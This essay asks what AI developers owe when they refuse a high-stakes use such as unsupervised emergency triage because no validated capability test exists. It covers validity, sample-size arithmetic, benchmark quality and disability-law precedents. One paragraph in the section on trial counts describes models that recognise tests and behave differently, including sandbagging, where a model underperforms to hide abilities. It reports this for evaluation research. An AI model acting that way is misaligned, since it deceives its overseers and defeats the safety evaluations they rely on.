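# Whether AI developers must justify refusing a high-stakes use when no validated capability test exists

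## What it means to refuse deployment for want of a test

A company that builds an AI model can refuse to let customers use it for a task where mistakes would hurt people. Sometimes it refuses because nobody has a reliable way to test whether the model is good enough for that task. There is no settled answer in AI governance to what the company then owes the people it turns away, which could be nothing, an explanation, or a real attempt to develop the missing test.

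Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to triage patients in its emergency department. The model would question patients as they arrive and decide how urgently each one needs a doctor, and no nurse would review its decisions. The hospital asks the company that developed the model for permission. The company refuses because it cannot tell whether the model is good or bad at triage.

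The company here is the developer, which trains the model and controls the terms on which others get access. The hospital would be the deployer, the organisation that uses the model on real cases. Deployment is when a model's outputs start to affect people outside the laboratory. The term covers both releasing a model to customers and putting it to one particular use. Triage is a high-stakes use, meaning one in which errors can kill, injure, or seriously damage people's rights or livelihoods. A refusal is the developer's decision, permanent or temporary, not to deploy a model or not to permit a particular use of it.

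Many capability tests measure what medical models can do or how reliably they do it, but the hospital's case lacks a validated test, meaning one with evidence that its results support the decision at hand. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, write in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that for triage with little or no clinician involved, "the evidence of safety does not yet exist." They cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public, in which three language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received tidy written cases, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem to them in conversation.

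Those three models are old now, but a similar gap turned up with newer ones. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They scored agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On completed patient records, the best model reached 0.701. The researchers then had the models follow a nurse's conversation with a patient as it unfolded and choose when to decide. On 50 such conversations, the best model reached 0.295, while three expert clinicians all scored 0.887 or higher. A later model may well do better, but even this harder test would not settle the hospital's question, because a language model wrote the conversations. Privacy rules prevent researchers from getting real ones. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) presents another benchmark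 of triage advice and warns that strong performance on it would not be enough to establish readiness for deployment.

### The forms a refusal takes

The broadest refusal is to withhold a model entirely, as AI companies have occasionally done with finished models. A developer can also release a model only to selected users. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models, people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

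A developer may also sell the model widely but forbid one use of it in the terms of service. The hospital would face such restrictions at two of the largest developers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in listed areas, including medicine. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any reading of an individual's symptoms for triage before anyone acts on it. (Its refusal to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons is also a restriction on use.) Both companies tie these medical rules to the stakes for the person affected. Neither rule mentions tests, so the hospital could not tell from the wording whether a better test would change the restriction.

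A developer can also delay, which means refusing a use only for now. A refusal for want of a test should be a delay, since the developer has named what would end it. But if nobody is working on the test, a hospital that was refused will have trouble telling the delay from a ban.

### Four grounds for refusing

A refusal alone doesn't show why the developer refused. The model may have failed a test. The developer may know that the model is dangerous in that use, or may think the use is wrong however well the model performs. Or the use may be untested, so the developer has little idea how well the model would perform.

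It helps to ask whether a trustworthy pass would reverse the refusal. If the developer thinks the use is wrong, no result would. If the model has failed a test or already done harm in that use, the developer can point to that evidence. If the use is untested, the result that would settle the matter is missing. It makes full sense to ask whether the developer should have looked for that result only in this last case, though real cases are often harder to separate.

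The line between a failed test and no test can be unclear. In February 2026 researchers in New York reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recommended too little urgency in more than half of the emergencies they gave it. Their study covered 960 interactions over 60 scenarios (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). But Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the emergency figure to four of those scenarios, repeated with variations, which produced 33 wrong answers out of 64. They could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the basic versions of the scenarios to six general models instead. On the four emergencies, those models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time in the original format, where they had to pick a lettered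 option, and 50% of the time when they answered a patient-style message in free text. In a separate asthma case the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Scores that depend this much on the answer format are weak grounds for saying that a model failed, so the use is closer to untested than the headline figure suggests.

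A failing result can also be fair but come from testing the wrong system. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system in which a language model selects the relevant telephone-triage guideline and answers each of its yes-or-no questions. The system chose the right level of care 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the model alone. If the hospital is proposing a system like that, the developer can learn rather little about it from a test the model failed on its own.

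Refusing because of a known danger is also hard to separate from refusing for lack of a test. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a language model that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. Its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and the clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice 59% of the time. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. A developer could cite these findings as a reasonable concern when it turns the hospital down. But they come from a related use in which a clinician made the final decision, so the developer would still have no result for unsupervised triage.

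Finally, no test could help with some uses that appear merely untested. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) discusses "Impossible AI", systems for tasks that nothing could validly perform. One example is reading criminality from a person's face, since critics say there is no such trait to read. OpenAI bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. One could defend that ban by saying that such predictions are unjust even when accurate, or that no accuracy figure for them would mean anything. Either way, the developer has nothing to assess. Triage is different because someone can check whether patients turned out to be seriously ill.

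### Why organisations drop AI systems

Developers rarely publish a single clear reason for refusing to deploy a system, and there is little evidence on how organisations make such decisions. In the most direct study, *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), Chappidi and Singh asked why organisations choose not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. They reviewed about 160 academic papers, news reports and other documents, sorted the reasons into six categories, and then looked for those reasons in two sets of real cases.

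One set of cases came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 91 involved a system that an organisation had abandoned, and in 77 of these the system was already in use. The other came from a survey with 28 usable responses from practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and 5 more that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but didn't. A case could fall under more than one category.

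| Reasons for abandoning a system | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from those affected, staff or critics | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Challenges in development, including testing | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time, computing power or expertise | 4 | 9 |

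The incident counts are best treated as rough, because four of the six differ between Chappidi and Singh's text and their table. For organisational dynamics, for example, the text gives 3 and the table gives 10. The contrast between the columns is real but unsurprising, since a database of controversies collects systems that upset people.

The table has no separate row for lack of evidence that a system works, and instead splits it across the development challenges. The 23 incident cases there mostly concern systems that had visibly performed badly, which is a reason to refuse deployment after a failed test, not for want of one. The survey is more useful. Among the 12 abandoned systems, two respondents reported being unable to conduct a proper evaluation or pilot, four reported undefined or unsuitable criteria for success, and four reported a lack of ground truth, meaning known correct answers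 to score the system against. Nine of the 12 systems had at least one of these gaps, while only two respondents said that the model performed too poorly. The figure of nine probably overstates the role of missing tests, because a team without ground truth will often struggle to train a system as well as to test it.

The two systems that the teams could not evaluate, a shopping tool and a support tool for software engineers, were not obviously high-stakes. The respondents gave eight reasons for dropping the first and fifteen for dropping the second. The survey case most like the hospital's was a system for spotting high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels. The team had no ground truth, but the respondent thought that news reports or a list of illegal fishing vessels could have been used instead, so some kind of test may have been possible. The team also worried about discrimination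 and privacy, so the lack of ground truth was not its only reason for stopping.

Among the public incidents, Chappidi and Singh single out an Italian algorithm for moving teachers between posts, which its owners abandoned because they could not evaluate it. They also found that an organisation may not give all its reasons for stopping. Critics faulted Alpaca, a Stanford language model, for spreading misinformation, but when Stanford took it offline, the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it. A stop is not always final, either. Malta halted a video-surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

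All of these organisations were dropping their own projects or tools they already used. None was a developer turning away a customer, so the study can't show how often developers refuse for want of a test. It does suggest that missing evidence often contributes to decisions to stop, usually alongside other reasons. Most of the surveyed practitioners also reported no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead, and an organisation that never recorded why it stopped will struggle to explain the decision later.

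### What the developer might owe, and to whom

On the least demanding view, the developer owes the hospital nothing. It sells access to a product and may decline a sale.

A duty to give reasons would require more. The developer would have to state and document its ground for refusing and, if that ground is that no trusted test exists, which tests it looked at and what was wrong with them. It could do all this without running any tests itself.

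A duty to assess would require the developer to attempt an individualised capability assessment before refusing. That means examining this model in this emergency department, with this hospital's staff and safeguards, instead of applying one rule to all medical uses. Since the duty would require only an attempt, the developer could still refuse if nobody could build a good enough test. It could also refuse if the model did badly, and would then have a stronger reason. Nobody seems to have proposed this duty in full, so this account is reconstructed from arguments about related questions.

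Current practice includes parts of both duties. OpenAI lets users appeal when they think it has made a mistake in enforcing its policy. It may also grant particular partners an exception after reviewing their identity, proposed use and safeguards. This review somewhat resembles an individual assessment, but OpenAI decides at its own discretion, and the factors it lists do not include measuring how well the model does the job.

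Whichever duty one favours, the developer must owe it to somebody. The hospital is the obvious candidate, since it made the request and could supply records and staff for an assessment. The developer may also owe it to the patients who would see a doctor sooner if the model worked, most of whom will never hear about the refusal. Other patients could be harmed by a bad system, so they have an interest in the refusal and in the safety of any trial. The public has an interest in knowing how a few companies decide who may use their models and for what.

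It matters to whom the developer must justify its refusal. A private letter to the hospital might fulfill a duty to give the hospital reasons, but the public would learn nothing from it. Patients who stood to benefit from the model would get little from a letter and possibly a good deal from an assessment. Nobody can tell beforehand which patients in an emergency waiting room the model would rush to a doctor and which it would send home with a brain bleed.

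## When a capability test counts as validated

A good score on completed patient records, as in the first of Srirag and colleagues' triage tests, is decent evidence that a model can read a finished record and judge how urgent the case is. The same score is weak evidence for letting the model question arriving patients and sort them without a nurse. Validity therefore depends on the claim or decision that a score is used to support, and nobody can tell whether a test is validated without knowing which decision it is for.

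Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) treat validity this way in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. One of their examples is software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. The disease leaves visible signs, and the software agreed closely with specialists' readings of the same photographs. This supports the claim that the software detects the disease in such photographs, but it doesn't yet support using the software to decide whom a particular clinic should treat, because that clinic may have different patients or worse cameras.

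In an older usage, validity is a property of the instrument. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls a measure, test or model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer meant to measure. This definition works well enough when the designer and the user want to know the same thing, but the hospital wants to know something that the designers of most medical benchmarks never set out to measure.

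### Kinds of validity

A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the job. A triage nurse asks questions, follows up vague answers, notices when somebody is getting worse, and copes with small children and people who speak little English. A test on completed records leaves most of this out, since somebody has already asked the questions. Mukundan and colleagues likewise point out that in diagnosis, a model can do well when it receives every relevant finding and still be bad at deciding what to ask.

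A test has construct validity if its score measures what people take it to measure. A triage test that marks an answer correct when it matches the urgency level a nurse chose measures agreement with nurses, who are sometimes wrong. Coston and colleagues describe this problem in criminal justice, where tools meant to predict reoffending often learn from re-arrest records. Police arrest people of different races at different rates, even for crimes those groups commit about equally often, so a tool can predict re-arrest accurately but reoffending poorly.

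Mukundan and colleagues give a short mathematical reason why more records of the same kind would not fix this. Let o stand for everything the hospital recorded about a patient, and z for how urgent the case really was, which nobody recorded. Multiplying the distribution of observed records, p(o), by any theory of the hidden urgency, q(z | o), gives a joint distribution p(o) × q(z | o). Summing that over all values of z gives back exactly p(o), whatever the theory. So a theory in which nurses are nearly always right and a theory in which they routinely underrate abdominal pain can fit the same records perfectly. To choose between them, the hospital needs a different kind of evidence or an assumption it can defend.

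Researchers can also check whether a test's scores correlate with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with measures of abilities that are supposed to be separate (discriminant validity). Coston and colleagues note that psychologists struggled to show discriminant validity for tests of social intelligence, because the scores closely followed those for mental alertness. A triage score might similarly measure skill at multiple-choice questions.

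Criterion validity is how well the score agrees with a separately measured outcome. For triage, the outcome might be whether the patient needed intensive care or died within two days. (When the outcome comes later, as here, this is usually called predictive validity.) Coston and colleagues cite a screening tool for reports of child maltreatment, whose scores also identified children at higher risk of later going to hospital with an injury. Triage complicates the comparison because the decision affects the outcome. A patient may recover quickly because a nurse rushed them to a doctor, and then look like a mild case in the records.

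External validity is whether a result holds for other people and places. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and they could apparently use clues about which hospital an image came from. Results can also depend on the staff. A trial showing that doctors do better with a model's help supports that combination of doctors, model and workflow. The doctors may have been catching the model's mistakes, and the hospital proposes to use the model without anyone there to catch them.

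Reliability is consistency across occasions, users and conditions. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have looked completely dependable after a few repeat runs in one answer format, but its answer reversed when the format changed. Reliability is also not enough for validity, because a model can be consistently wrong, for example by sending home every patient with crushing chest pain.

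### Floors and ceilings

To determine whether the model is competent enough for the hospital, someone has to establish a floor, a minimum level of performance that the model reaches in actual use. A developer who worries that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon must instead establish a ceiling, by showing that nobody can get more than a certain amount of help from the model, however hard they try.

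A test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities more easily than an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may have been given a poor prompt, too few attempts or no access to a useful tool. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's abilities elicitation, and they have no principled way to know when they have finished. In one benchmark from that period, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the 5% was far below its upper limit.

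Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish an upper bound on a model's capability for misuse, because they only have to get more out of the model than the people who might misuse it. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. They can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a state's intelligence service, and they lose most of their advantages if someone steals the model.

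The floor the hospital needs is still hard to establish. A single success shows what a model *can* do, but the hospital needs to know what the model will do nearly every time it triages patients in that particular emergency department. Barnett and Thiergart recognise this difficulty. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of questions correctly can be expected to get about 60% right on further questions from the same set, but real work doesn't come from a standard set.

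Developers have worked out indirect ways to argue for a ceiling on a model's capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three. A developer can show that a new model is weaker in every respect than one it has already judged safe. It can show that the model lacks a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can have novices attempt a simulated version of the dangerous project and compare how far they get with and without the model. Each method gives a usable answer but relies on an assumption. For instance, the comparison with an older model is of little use for the most capable model yet built, and the bottleneck argument fails if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck.

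A ceiling also becomes harder to find as models improve, because evaluators run out of tasks that a model fails and so learn little about how much better it might be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR attributes the widening of such intervals to a benchmark that the best models had begun to exhaust.

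### How many trials a floor takes

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error with a fraction p of patients, and the hospital runs n trials that are independent of each other and representative of its patients. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so one solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

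So the hospital would need about 300 trials without an error to show an error rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. If the model makes a single error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials. If a model had handled all 50 conversations in Srirag and colleagues' harder test perfectly, its true error rate could still have been as high as 6%.

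Only patients with a real emergency count toward the sample, because a model can't miss an emergency in anyone else. If 1 arrival in 20 is a real emergency, observing 30,000 emergencies requires 600,000 arrivals, or about eight years at a department that sees 200 people a day. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about ten months.

The formula works only if somebody can recognise an error. METR estimates that finding the length of task that models complete 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with faulty scoring in far fewer than 1% of them. The number of tasks is in line with the formula. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model scores 98%. Even the expert clinicians who took Srirag and colleagues' triage test didn't agree perfectly with its key. The hospital can't use such a key to measure an error rate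 of 1 in 10,000. It would have to count something more clear-cut, such as patients who collapsed after the model told them to wait.

It is also easy to write test cases that aren't independent, as with the repeated scenarios behind ChatGPT Health's emergency figure. A model that misjudges one version of a scenario will probably misjudge the others, so 64 answers to four scenarios may provide little more information than four answers.

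Unrepresentative test cases are a more serious problem, because running more trials doesn't fix it. Suppose the hospital tests the model only on the 90% of its patients who speak English well, and the model makes dangerous errors with 5% of the rest. The model could pass 30,000 trials without a mistake and still make dangerous errors with 1 patient in 200 overall. A deliberately hard test has the opposite effect and overstates how often the model fails. Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which doctors looked for failures by putting 222 patients' questions to four public chatbots. The doctors judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot, but these results can't show how often unsafe answers occur in ordinary use.

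It is hard even to define a representative sample of conversations, because what a patient types depends on what the model has just asked. A new model or screen layout therefore produces different conversations. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that benchmark averages can't serve as guarantees for open-ended use unless someone justifies the link between the test conversations and future ones. They think justifying that link is more feasible for a bounded workflow, which is one argument for having the model ask fixed questions.

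The arithmetic also fails if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Even 30,000 clean trials would then show only how the model behaves when tested. Barnett and Thiergart worry mainly about sandbagging, where a model hides a dangerous ability by underperforming, which would make a ceiling look lower than it is. A floor can look higher than it is if the model takes more care with an obvious test case than with a real patient. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to check whether a low score reflects sandbagging or a refusal to answer, but that check would not detect a score that is too high.

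### How well current tests do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on the quality of tests. It reviews 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, drawn from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts examined how each benchmark defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

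| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the 53.4% is on the high side, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Almost half of the definitions were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues also give an example of how a convenient source of questions can distort a result. Mathematics exams written for students without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers.

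When two reviewers coded the same paper for the review, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also omits tests that companies published without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Still, most of these benchmarks exist to compare models, and a benchmark can do that tolerably well without supporting a decision about a particular use. The most informative row for the hospital is the comparison with a more realistic setting, which more than two thirds of the papers lacked.

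Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and are becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in METR's original set, and calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. For example, if two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they work 3,200 hours before anyone tests a model.

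Much important work also has no answer that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models of a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will stay hard to establish. Triage falls in between, because it calls for judgement on incomplete information, but it often becomes clear later whether the judgement was right.

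*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published the same month, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. So even on the checkable tasks, METR's data seem to give good grounds for claims about how fast models are improving but rougher grounds for claims about how capable one model is, and a developer needs the second kind to decide whether to permit a use.

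The headline horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is far too low for an emergency department. For Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes when the required success rate rose to 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR wrote in its January note that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that its task set was too small to measure horizons at 99%.

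OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's models do worse on real work from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. The variation between tasks within OpenAI is perhaps more instructive, since agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single average for "research tasks" would mislead a manager about both jobs, just as one for "medical tasks" could mislead the hospital.

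### When the evidence is missing

Coston and colleagues set out minimum conditions for justifying the use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. An organisation should ask whether it can turn the decision into a prediction problem using the data it has, whether the model fits the values of the people affected, and whether the model will stay reliable as circumstances change. They put validity ahead of values such as fairness because it is hard to judge whether a tool treats people fairly without knowing what it measures.

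Coston and colleagues also object to checklists that ask whether a team has completed every step before release, because such lists make deployment the default and encourage people to dismiss doubts. They want the team to ask instead whether a model is appropriate in the setting at all, and they place their work in a tradition of refusing technology. But that question is open, and asking it doesn't support refusing by default any more than deploying by default.

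Mukundan and colleagues go further and set out what should happen after an assessment. In their main example, an employer wants to automatically reject job applicants using a model that predicts whether a person will stay for a year. The model did well on past employees, but managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence.

The proposal makes three claims, and the accuracy figure supports at most part of one. The forecast has been checked only on people the company chose to hire, so it may not hold for all applicants. The claim about diligence has no support, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. Even a perfect forecast would not show that automatic rejection leads to better hiring. Mukundan and colleagues would have an assessor make the company withdraw the claim about diligence, including from its guidance to managers. The company would have to wait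 to use automatic rejection until it had evidence about real applicants and the policy's effects, which might come from a supervised trial or a comparison with a validated test of the work itself.

Their framework has four possible findings. The right-hand column below applies it to the hospital.

| Finding | Response | In triage |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "The model has good clinical instincts" |
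| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get the evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | The model has never faced real arrivals |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | The model drafts an assessment and a nurse decides |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and review past decisions | The model repeatedly misses strokes |

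The hospital's request falls in the second row. A developer that refuses is withholding reliance, one of the three acceptable responses, and the framework does not require it to seek the evidence first. So the framework gives little support to a duty to assess. It fits better with a duty to give reasons, since it calls for a reasoned decision about which uses the evidence permits. It also allows a controlled evaluation before anyone approves the use. Applying the framework to developers that decline to supply AI extends the original argument, which concerns institutions that want to rely on it.

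Under the framework, an employer must not treat uncertainty about an applicant as proof of bad character. Similarly, a developer without a validated test may call its model unproven for triage but has no basis for calling it unsafe.

### Stating the standard

Validation comes in degrees. The triage tests so far provide some evidence about reading records, less about conversations with simulated patients, and hardly any about a working emergency department. A company's statement that "no validated test exists" means little unless the company also says what evidence it would count as validation.

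Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold. They want assessors to set the standard before testing where they can, and to justify it by how serious the errors are, whether they can be reversed and what the alternatives are. For triage, a developer might require 95% confidence that this version of the model tells fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's emergency patients to wait. The hospital would then know that it needs to test the model on about 3,000 emergencies without an error, and could argue for a stricter or looser standard. Without a stated standard, the developer can find fault with any test the hospital brings, and the hospital can claim that any respectable benchmark score is enough.

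A stated standard can also be applied to current practice. Mukundan and colleagues hold that human procedures need the same scrutiny as the AI systems that might replace them. For example, a developer might require fewer than 1 dangerous error in 10,000 emergencies, and the hospital may well have never shown that its nurses meet that standard.

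## What an individualised capability assessment would consist of

An individualised assessment checks the hospital's model against a stated standard, so someone has to decide exactly what to test. A developer can avoid this decision with a class rule, such as "no language model may triage patients without a nurse," which it can apply without examining any model or hospital.

### What the assessment covers

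The hospital's case has five parts, and a change to any of them could change the result. The first is the model version, with its instructions and tools. The second is the task, since sorting adults who walk in is a different job from sorting children or ambulance arrivals. The third is the deployer, because a patient the model wrongly tells to wait is in more danger where the wait is six hours than where it is twenty minutes. The fourth is the safeguards, such as a nurse who walks through the waiting room every half hour and may notice somebody getting worse. The fifth is the affected population, which here is the patients who come to this department.

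Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue for nearly the same unit. They would authorise one deployment in one domain, never a model in general. They reject the view that nobody should deploy AI in fields such as health care until researchers can explain how it works inside. They argue that societies license surgeons without a theory of the surgeon's brain, relying on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence.

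Their main evidence is that a model's ability varies a lot between similar tasks. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. The model is long out of date, and a current one might do that task well, but the argument depends on whether ability is still uneven across tasks. If it is, a ban on all uses will block some good ones and a general approval will allow some bad ones.

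Konrad and colleagues then propose a standard with six components. Authorisation should cover a defined domain, someone should be able to check the outputs, and someone should monitor the system after release. There should also be a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each component of a deployment d scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest score:

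VC(d) = min(v₁(d), …, v₆(d))

A single zero therefore blocks authorisation. Excellent test results would not help the hospital if it had no plan for switching the model off.

A full set of ones only makes a deployment eligible for consideration, so the developer could still refuse. Konrad and colleagues also assign verification mainly to whoever builds a model into a consequential workflow, which here is the hospital. Their argument gives good support for basing permission on individual assessments, but much less for the idea that a developer owes one before refusing.

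### Testing people before excluding them

American disability law already restricts blanket rules about classes of people. An employer may turn away a disabled applicant who would pose a "direct threat", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions* (2014) define as a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate or reduce. The employer must base this conclusion on an individualised assessment of the person's present ability to do the job safely, considering how long the risk would last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm is. The Great Lakes ADA Center's *Direct Threat Under the ADA* explains that the requirement exists to stop employers from excluding people because of fears, stereotypes and myths about a disability.

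The rule requires a reasonable medical judgement, not a validated test. The judgement must be based on the most current medical knowledge or the "best available objective evidence", so an employer can't turn someone away just because the evidence is imperfect. The employer must also consider whether an accommodation would reduce the risk without causing undue hardship, which depends partly on its cost and the employer's resources. A developer following the same approach would consider whether extra safeguards could make the hospital's plan acceptable before rejecting it.

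The employer may still say no. Guidance reproduced by Corada, a website on disability law, gives the example of a carpentry job with power saws and an applicant who often loses consciousness without warning. If no accommodation would reduce the risk, the employer need not hire the applicant. The National Law Review describes a case that ExxonMobil won despite conflicting medical opinions, because the company had compared the worker's condition in detail with the job's demands.

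The closest precedent for a duty to assess is the case of Terry Grismer, a mining-truck operator in British Columbia who wanted to keep working after a stroke destroyed most of his left-side peripheral vision (Gillespie, 2010, *Determining fitness to drive*). The province's Superintendent of Motor Vehicles cancelled his driving licence because his field of vision was narrower than 120 degrees. The Superintendent made exceptions to this standard in other cases, but never for people with Grismer's condition. Grismer kept applying and passed the required tests, but still did not get a licence. According to the Council of Canadians with Disabilities' *Grismer Case Factum*, the standard came from a guide for physicians, not a regulation, so it was somewhat like a company's own usage policy.

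The Supreme Court of Canada (1999) ruled in favour of Grismer's estate. Under the province's human rights code, once a claimant shows that a standard is discriminatory on its face, the authority must prove that the standard serves a purpose connected to the authority's function, that it adopted the standard in good faith, and that it cannot accommodate the claimant without undue hardship. Hardship can mean impossibility, serious risk or excessive cost.

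The Superintendent failed to prove hardship. His goal was reasonable road safety, not absolute safety, and he had not shown that everyone with the condition would fall short of it, or that individual testing was too dangerous or expensive. At least two road tests for people with this condition already existed. Simulating an emergency on the road might be risky, but many driving tests involve danger and examiners find ways to reduce it. The Superintendent gave no precise cost figures, and the Court held that a general impression of extra expense would not usually be enough.

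The Court found that Grismer was discriminated against because he was denied a chance to prove he could drive safely, not because he was denied the licence. It added that giving him that chance did not require lower safety standards. The proposed duty to assess has almost the same structure, since the developer may refuse a use but must allow a fair test first. However, the Court relied partly on tests that already existed, and it counts impossibility as a hardship. The ruling is therefore a good precedent for requiring developers to use an existing but imperfect test, and a poor one for requiring them to invent a test.

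A later case in the same province shows how much harm skipping the assessment can do. William Bolster was born with poor eyesight and had driven trucks for a living for 13 years when the Superintendent cancelled his licence without notice in October 1998. Three eye specialists reviewed his file and concluded that he should not drive trucks, one of them "regardless of the driving history". More than five years later, Bolster took an individual driving assessment, and the Superintendent gave him back the same licence with the same restrictions.

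The estimated cost of that assessment was C$1,145. A human rights tribunal awarded Bolster C$141,939 in lost wages and held that refusing to pay for the assessment when he could not afford it was also discriminatory. The province challenged the award in the Supreme Court of British Columbia and lost (*HMTQ v. Bolster & BC Human Rights Tribunal*, 2005). According to the legal database vLex, it then appealed, arguing that it should not owe compensation for the period before the Grismer ruling. One case can't show how often specialists are wrong in this way, but these three relied mainly on an eye test, while the road test measured his ability to drive.

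### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) apply similar reasoning to decisions that rely on algorithms, such as a bank using a score to decide whether to approve a loan. These rules are built to do well on average, so each one misjudges some people. Nobody can tell beforehand who those people are, because anyone who could would correct the rule. High average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a rule suits a particular person. Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker who might inflict serious harm must first take due care to rule out that the person is an exception, while a brief check is enough if the possible harm is small.

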